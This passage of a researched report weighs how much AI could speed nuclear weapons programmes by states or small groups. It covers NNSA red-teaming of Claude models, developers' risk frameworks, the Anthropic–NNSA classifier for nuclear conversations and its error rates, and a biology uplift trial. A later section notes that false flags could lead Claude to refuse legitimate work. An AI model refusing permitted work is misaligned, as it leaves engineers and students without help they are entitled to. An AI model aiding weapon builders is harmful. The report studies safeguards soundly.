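| Material already available, no AI | None | 3 years | 3 years |
| Material already available, AI halves the design time | None | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |

Halving the design time would not produce a weapon any sooner, because the state would still have to wait for the material. The state might need fewer designers, but judging by the Nth Country figures, their salaries would be a tiny part of its costs. Saving one year in eight on the plants would do more to speed up the project than halving the design time.

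Faster design would matter more to a state that already has its fissile material, because each month saved would bring the weapon closer, provided that design was the slowest remaining task. Before June 2025, Iran was nearer to this position than to that of a state starting from nothing.

If a state still has to produce its fissile material, AI agents would bring its first weapon forward only if they shortened the work on the production plants. Some of that work is engineering on a computer. Much of it is constructing buildings, making large numbers of machines, testing them and running them for long periods, which takes time even with excellent plans. The Soviet Union, for example, had to shut down its first plutonium production reactor for repairs. Better analysis might have shortened that delay, but nobody can say by how much.

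### Five easier steps out of twenty

A terrorist group needs many things to go right, so the chance of success is more informative than the time it would take. Mueller gave such a group an even chance at each of twenty steps, which makes its overall chance about 1 in 1,050,000. Suppose that AI raises its chance at five of them from 50 to 90 per cent:

0.9^5 × 0.5^15 = 0.000018, or about 1 in 55,000

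The group is now about 19 times as likely to succeed, but it still has a 99.998 per cent chance of failure.

The group's overall chance then depends heavily on the fifteen steps that AI has not made easier. If one of them is obtaining fissile material, and good security reduces the chance of doing so from 50 per cent to one in a thousand, the overall chance falls to about 1 in 28 million. If that step is impossible, the overall chance is zero, however much AI helps with the rest. The Frontier Model Forum emphasises material for this reason.

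The same help would be far more dangerous if a capable group received it. Suppose a group already has a 90 per cent chance at fifteen steps, including obtaining material, and a 50 per cent chance at the other five. If AI raises those five to 90 per cent, the group's overall chance goes from about 1 in 155 to about 1 in 8. Both groups become 19 times as likely to succeed, but the capable group's chance rises by more than 11 percentage points, compared with less than 0.002 percentage points for the average group.

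Agents could make more than five steps easier, which would raise the multiplier. They could open a closed step only by helping the group get past the people and barriers guarding the material. Like Mueller's original figure, these results assume that the steps are independent and that the group gets only one try at each.

### Who gains more, a state or a small group?

The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought states with strong technical expertise would gain the most from AI. Such a state can train models on its own secret data, check their answers and use the results in its laboratories. Small groups and weaker states would mostly use public models, which help with basic information but do not provide equipment or practical experience. Bajema and Zarka sum up the effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", and judge that AI does not significantly reduce the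 overall cost or risk of a programme.

A state with good laboratories also needs the help least. Bajema and Zarka point out that weapon builders solved many of the technical problems decades ago, so a government may see little reason to risk a new method when an old one works. A lack of technical ability was not the main reason Japan and Sweden didn't build a bomb. AI could help an advanced state work faster or more efficiently without changing its decision about whether to build one.

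The largest change might therefore come in a state between these extremes, with money, some industry and competent institutions but few nuclear specialists. Allison and Herzog argue that governments once deterred by the task's complexity may come to think they can build a bomb. This is plausible, but such a government would still face sanctions and the threat of attack. Libya had money and few specialists, but its institutions worked so badly that it probably could not have made much use of an agent's advice.

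A small group might gain more knowledge relative to what it started with. Levi stressed that a group good at violence or crime may have no competent engineers. AI could fill some of that gap. But participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Specialists at a state laboratory can catch a bad answer, but a group using AI in place of specialists may not discover the mistake until the work fails. Bajema and Zarka's experts also observed that non-state groups usually stick to methods they know.

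None of this would enable a group without fissile material to build a weapon. A group that somehow had enough would have passed the hardest step, and help with the remaining work could then determine whether it failed or built a crude device. AI could therefore make the theft of fissile material more dangerous, and good security at nuclear sites more valuable, even if no model ever helps anyone steal it.

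## What have AI developers and governments tested, and what safeguards exist?

Most of what the public knows about AI and nuclear weapons comes from expert judgement. Testing models could provide firmer evidence, and the US government has run some tests since 2024, but the findings are secret. The best public evidence about AI and weapons-related skills comes from biology.

### The government's tests of Claude

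In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing the models behind Anthropic's Claude chatbot. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported the work that November. The agency's specialists "red-teamed" the models, trying to get dangerous answers out of them as a malicious user might. They started with Claude 3 Sonnet, and a pilot programme that ran until February 2025 let them test its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

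The NNSA was well suited to the testing because its staff can recognise an answer that would help a weapon builder, which a private company mostly can't do. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. Outsiders know which models the agency tested and roughly when, but not what it asked, how it graded the answers, or whether the models gave more help than a good library. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

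After a year of this work, Anthropic and the NNSA began building a tool to detect dangerous conversations. A cautious company might have built the same tool even if the test results were reassuring, so we can't conclude from it that the results were alarming.

Testing has since become broader, but not more open. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished its framework for these tests by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The public doesn't know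 whether the process included any nuclear questions.

### What do developers' policies say about nuclear risk?

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, originally planned to track a category of risks that included nuclear and radiological threats, rating the category from low to critical. For its o1 model, the company recruited nine specialists in nuclear and radiological topics. To examine the worst case, it had them question a version that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

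In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to a list of "Research Categories", which do not meet all five of its criteria for close tracking. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a closely tracked capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to severe harm. The harm must also be sufficiently severe, not possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

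OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear risk fails. It says some of these categories need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and this seems to apply to nuclear risk. If a model became able to significantly speed up the secret development of a nuclear weapon, OpenAI would strengthen its AI safeguards in consultation with the US government.

OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into three tiers, but the definitions of the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats. Read literally, the framework has no tier for a model that gave substantial help with a nuclear weapon.

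OpenAI says that building a working nuclear weapon takes a great deal of expertise, much of it classified, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. It adds that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The history of nuclear programmes supports the point about material and equipment. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish a detailed test, but it doesn't explain the missing tier, because a company could state how much help with nuclear weapons it would consider unacceptable and leave the testing to people with security clearances.

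OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model and its safety tests. Its summary of the most severe risks rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. The summary includes no nuclear rating.

OpenAI reports its scores on biology tests, so outsiders can question whether the tests measure real laboratory skill. Astra scored 56 per cent on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, while 36 human experts averaged 22 per cent. On another test, which asked it to correct laboratory procedures, it scored 41 per cent, below the 54 per cent that marks a strong expert. Outsiders can't scrutinise a nuclear evaluation this way if nobody has published its questions and scores.

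Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also groups the four kinds of risk together. This grouping is common and convenient, but the amount of evidence about each risk can differ greatly. There are public tests and experiments on biological risk, but hardly any on nuclear risk.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that came out of its work with the NNSA. A classifier is an AI system that sorts text into categories, and this one is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

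The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs based on its red-teaming, written at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations.

They solved this with artificial prompts. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of harmful and benign prompts and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts.

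The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, labelled the other 5.2 per cent benign, and did not flag any of the benign prompts. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the missed prompts as harmless conversations labelled harmful, but was later corrected.

### What can 300 prompts show?

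Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were benign, but its three percentages imply an answer. If b is the benign share, the overall accuracy is the detection rate for the harmful prompts plus a perfect score for the benign ones:

0.948 × (1 − b) + 1 × b = 0.962

b = 0.014 / 0.052 = 0.27

About 27 per cent of the prompts were therefore benign. If the set held exactly 300 prompts, 81 were benign and 219 were harmful, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

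The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, which is encouraging but does not show that it never flags benign conversations by mistake. If its true error rate were 3.7 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.963^81) of making no errors on 81 prompts. By the usual statistical standard, the test therefore rules out only error rates above roughly 3.7 per cent. With 219 harmful prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 91 and 97 per cent.

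These ranges account only for random sampling error. They apply to real conversations only if those resemble the artificial ones, and Anthropic says the artificial ones were clearer examples than real traffic provides. If the company had already used some of the same prompts to adjust the classifier, the results would overstate its performance on new ones.

### Why rare misuse makes flags unreliable

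Nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably harmless, so even a false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent could flag many harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of a million such conversations are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag at different false-positive rates, all compatible with Anthropic's test.

| True false-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
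|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 95 | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | 95 | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | About half |

The proportion of harmful conversations in this example is invented, because nobody has published the real one. But the example shows why 96 per cent accuracy does not mean that a flagged conversation is 96 per cent likely to be harmful. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

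The classifier produces some false positives in real use. After Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic, events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors in a later review step it calls hierarchical summarisation, in which an AI system looks at several flagged conversations together. The additional context showed that these were harmless.

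Reviewing the flagged conversations in a second step can help a great deal. In the row with a 1 per cent error rate, if the review cleared 99 per cent of the harmless conversations and kept 95 per cent of the harmful ones, about 100 harmless and 90 harmful conversations would remain. Almost half of the remaining flags would then be correct, instead of one in 106. Human investigators could deal with 190 cases much more easily than with 10,000. However, the review would wrongly clear about five harmful conversations, and it can't recover those that the classifier missed, because it covers only flagged conversations.

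A classifier that misses 5 per cent of harmful conversations may miss a smaller share of dangerous users, because a serious project would involve many conversations. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would miss all three harmful conversations by the same person only about once in 7,000 cases. In practice the errors are probably related, because one person tends to ask for things in a similar way. The chance of missing all three would then be higher, though still lower than the chance of missing a single conversation.

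The number of harmful conversations the classifier catches also depends on how much traffic it monitors. Anthropic's announcement described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of traffic, but did not give the percentage. If it monitored half of all conversations, it would catch about 47 in 100 harmful ones. The classifier also has no effect on other developers' models unless they adopt something similar. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that they could.

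Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This shows that it works on live traffic, but prompts written to look dangerous are probably among the easiest to detect.

### Does the work assume a danger that nobody has shown?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected to the whole project in *Wired* in 2025. She argued that it assumes AI models have capabilities that nobody has shown they have. In her view, if the NNSA tested a model that had never learned sensitive nuclear information, the model might fail to produce dangerous answers only because it lacked that information, so the result would be a poor basis for a safeguard. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work prepares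 for future risks, and that the classifier is an example.

Khlaaf is right that neither Anthropic nor the government has publicly shown that Claude could give significant help with a nuclear weapon. The existence of a classifier does not show it either. Austin Long argues that AI needs data from nuclear tests to improve weapon design. A commercial model presumably has no access to such data, which is another reason to doubt that Claude could help significantly.

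A safeguard can be worth having before anyone has demonstrated the danger, especially if it costs little. Models have improved quickly, and a company that waited for proof might have to build its defences after releasing a dangerous model. The classifier looks for signs of what the user is trying to do, so it can work even if the model contains no secret information. Someone who asks for help with a bomb and gets a useless answer may still be worth investigating.

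Some people try to use AI models for weapons engineering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists developing conventional weapons among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The classifier's drawbacks mainly affect legitimate users. Nuclear engineers, students and historians ask questions that resemble a weapon builder's, and too many false flags could discourage them or lead Claude to refuse useful work. If Khlaaf is right that current models can't help much with a weapon, these users are burdened for little immediate benefit. Anthropic found no false positives, which would be the best answer to this concern if it had tested more than about 81 benign prompts.

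### Why outsiders can't check the results

Publishing the NNSA's findings could settle much of this dispute, but US secrecy law restricts what can be published. To grade a model's answer about weapon design, an evaluator has to know the correct answer, which is often Restricted Data if it goes beyond textbook physics. Researchers with a clearance can tell a correct guess from a plausible mistake, but they can't publish which it is. Others can compare the model's answer only with public literature, which may not be enough to tell.

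Even a list of the test questions would show which topics the government considers sensitive, and a score for each answer would confirm which of the model's statements were true. Norris Bradbury saw the same problem with the Pennsylvania manuscript in 1946. A correct answer from a model might also be "born secret."

The government could still publish more than it does, including how many questions it asked, whether it compared the models with ordinary search engines, and whether it found any meaningful uplift. It gave a verdict of this kind on the Nth Country Experiment. But a series of such verdicts could show hostile governments which model was worth using. That risk is a stronger reason not to announce that a particular model is dangerous than not to describe how the tests work.

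### What measured uplift looks like

Biologists have been able to test openly how much AI helps novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

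Participants were randomly assigned to a group of 76 that could use the internet but no AI models, or a group of 77 that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance would therefore be due to the AI models.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in their main measure, the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Growing cells was the central task with the highest success rate, and 69 per cent of the AI group managed it, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the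 researchers monitored.

Because there were so few successes, the researchers later combined the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI assistance made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the assistance could also have made success less likely. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

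The trial was too small to detect a modest improvement in completion of the whole sequence. Reliably detecting an increase from 6.6 to about 9 per cent, a factor of 1.4, would take well over a thousand people in each group. The result is better evidence against a very large effect. It also applies only to the models of mid-2025 and to novices who were still learning how to use them. Later agents might do better, though participants would still have to do the manual work.

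The details fit the history of tacit knowledge. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often recommended the wrong materials for a more specialised task. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because it shows people carrying out procedures. Over the eight weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Impressions of usefulness and high scores on written tests are therefore poor substitutes for a comparison like this one.

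### Why is there no nuclear equivalent?

Secrecy is only part of the reason. Hong and colleagues could have participants carry out most of a real process in eight weeks, in an ordinary biological laboratory. Producing fissile material takes years and an industrial plant, and no government would let volunteers try. Researchers also couldn't recruit enough teams. Even a trial done only on paper would need dozens of teams for a useful comparison, and the Nth Country team alone took nearly three years.

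That experiment also had no comparison group, so it could not show how much any one source had helped the team. A government laboratory could improve on it by giving some teams AI models and others only ordinary search engines and software, then having weapon designers judge the results. The trial would have to be secret and would measure only the part of the work that depends most on explicit knowledge.

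Researchers could also study some of the industrial skills openly, by testing whether AI assistance helps inexperienced engineers build and run demanding but harmless equipment. The results would not transfer directly to a nuclear plant, but they would test the claim that AI can replace some practical experience. Such tests would be more informative than asking models written questions about nuclear physics.

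### The Asilomar principles

Several non-proliferation specialists want developers and governments to agree on common rules instead of leaving these decisions to each company. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 experts from universities, governments, national laboratories and the AI industry. They met at Asilomar in California, where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

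*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, published by Berke, Herzog and colleagues in June 2026, lists seven principles that resulted from the conference. The conference's Secretariat adopted them after the discussions. The participants did not sign them, and they are not binding.

Under the fourth principle, AI developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these "lower practical barriers to weapons use or proliferation", and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. OpenAI's policy of consulting the government if nuclear risk increases partly meets this principle. But the principle does not specify what a nuclear assessment should include or who should check it, and secrecy makes both questions difficult to answer.

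Berke and colleagues also want AI to improve the monitoring of nuclear activities. They want governments to protect the models that inspectors use, so that states can't learn from them how to avoid detection. They call for defences against AI-assisted attacks on nuclear sites, including attempts to steal material. They also say that limits on access to dangerous capabilities should be combined with efforts to reduce the reasons for wanting a weapon. The restraint of Sweden and Japan supports this point. Another principle is that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

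In *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, an accompanying article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which capabilities need closer examination or limits. They argue that companies usually learn about serious risks long before governments can respond, but often stop short of restricting products that make money. For nuclear questions, at least some members of the forum would need security clearances, and the public would have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

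Governments have been slow to agree on anything similar. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which is a different problem from their spread. Herzog and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 NPT review conference removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft of the outcome document.
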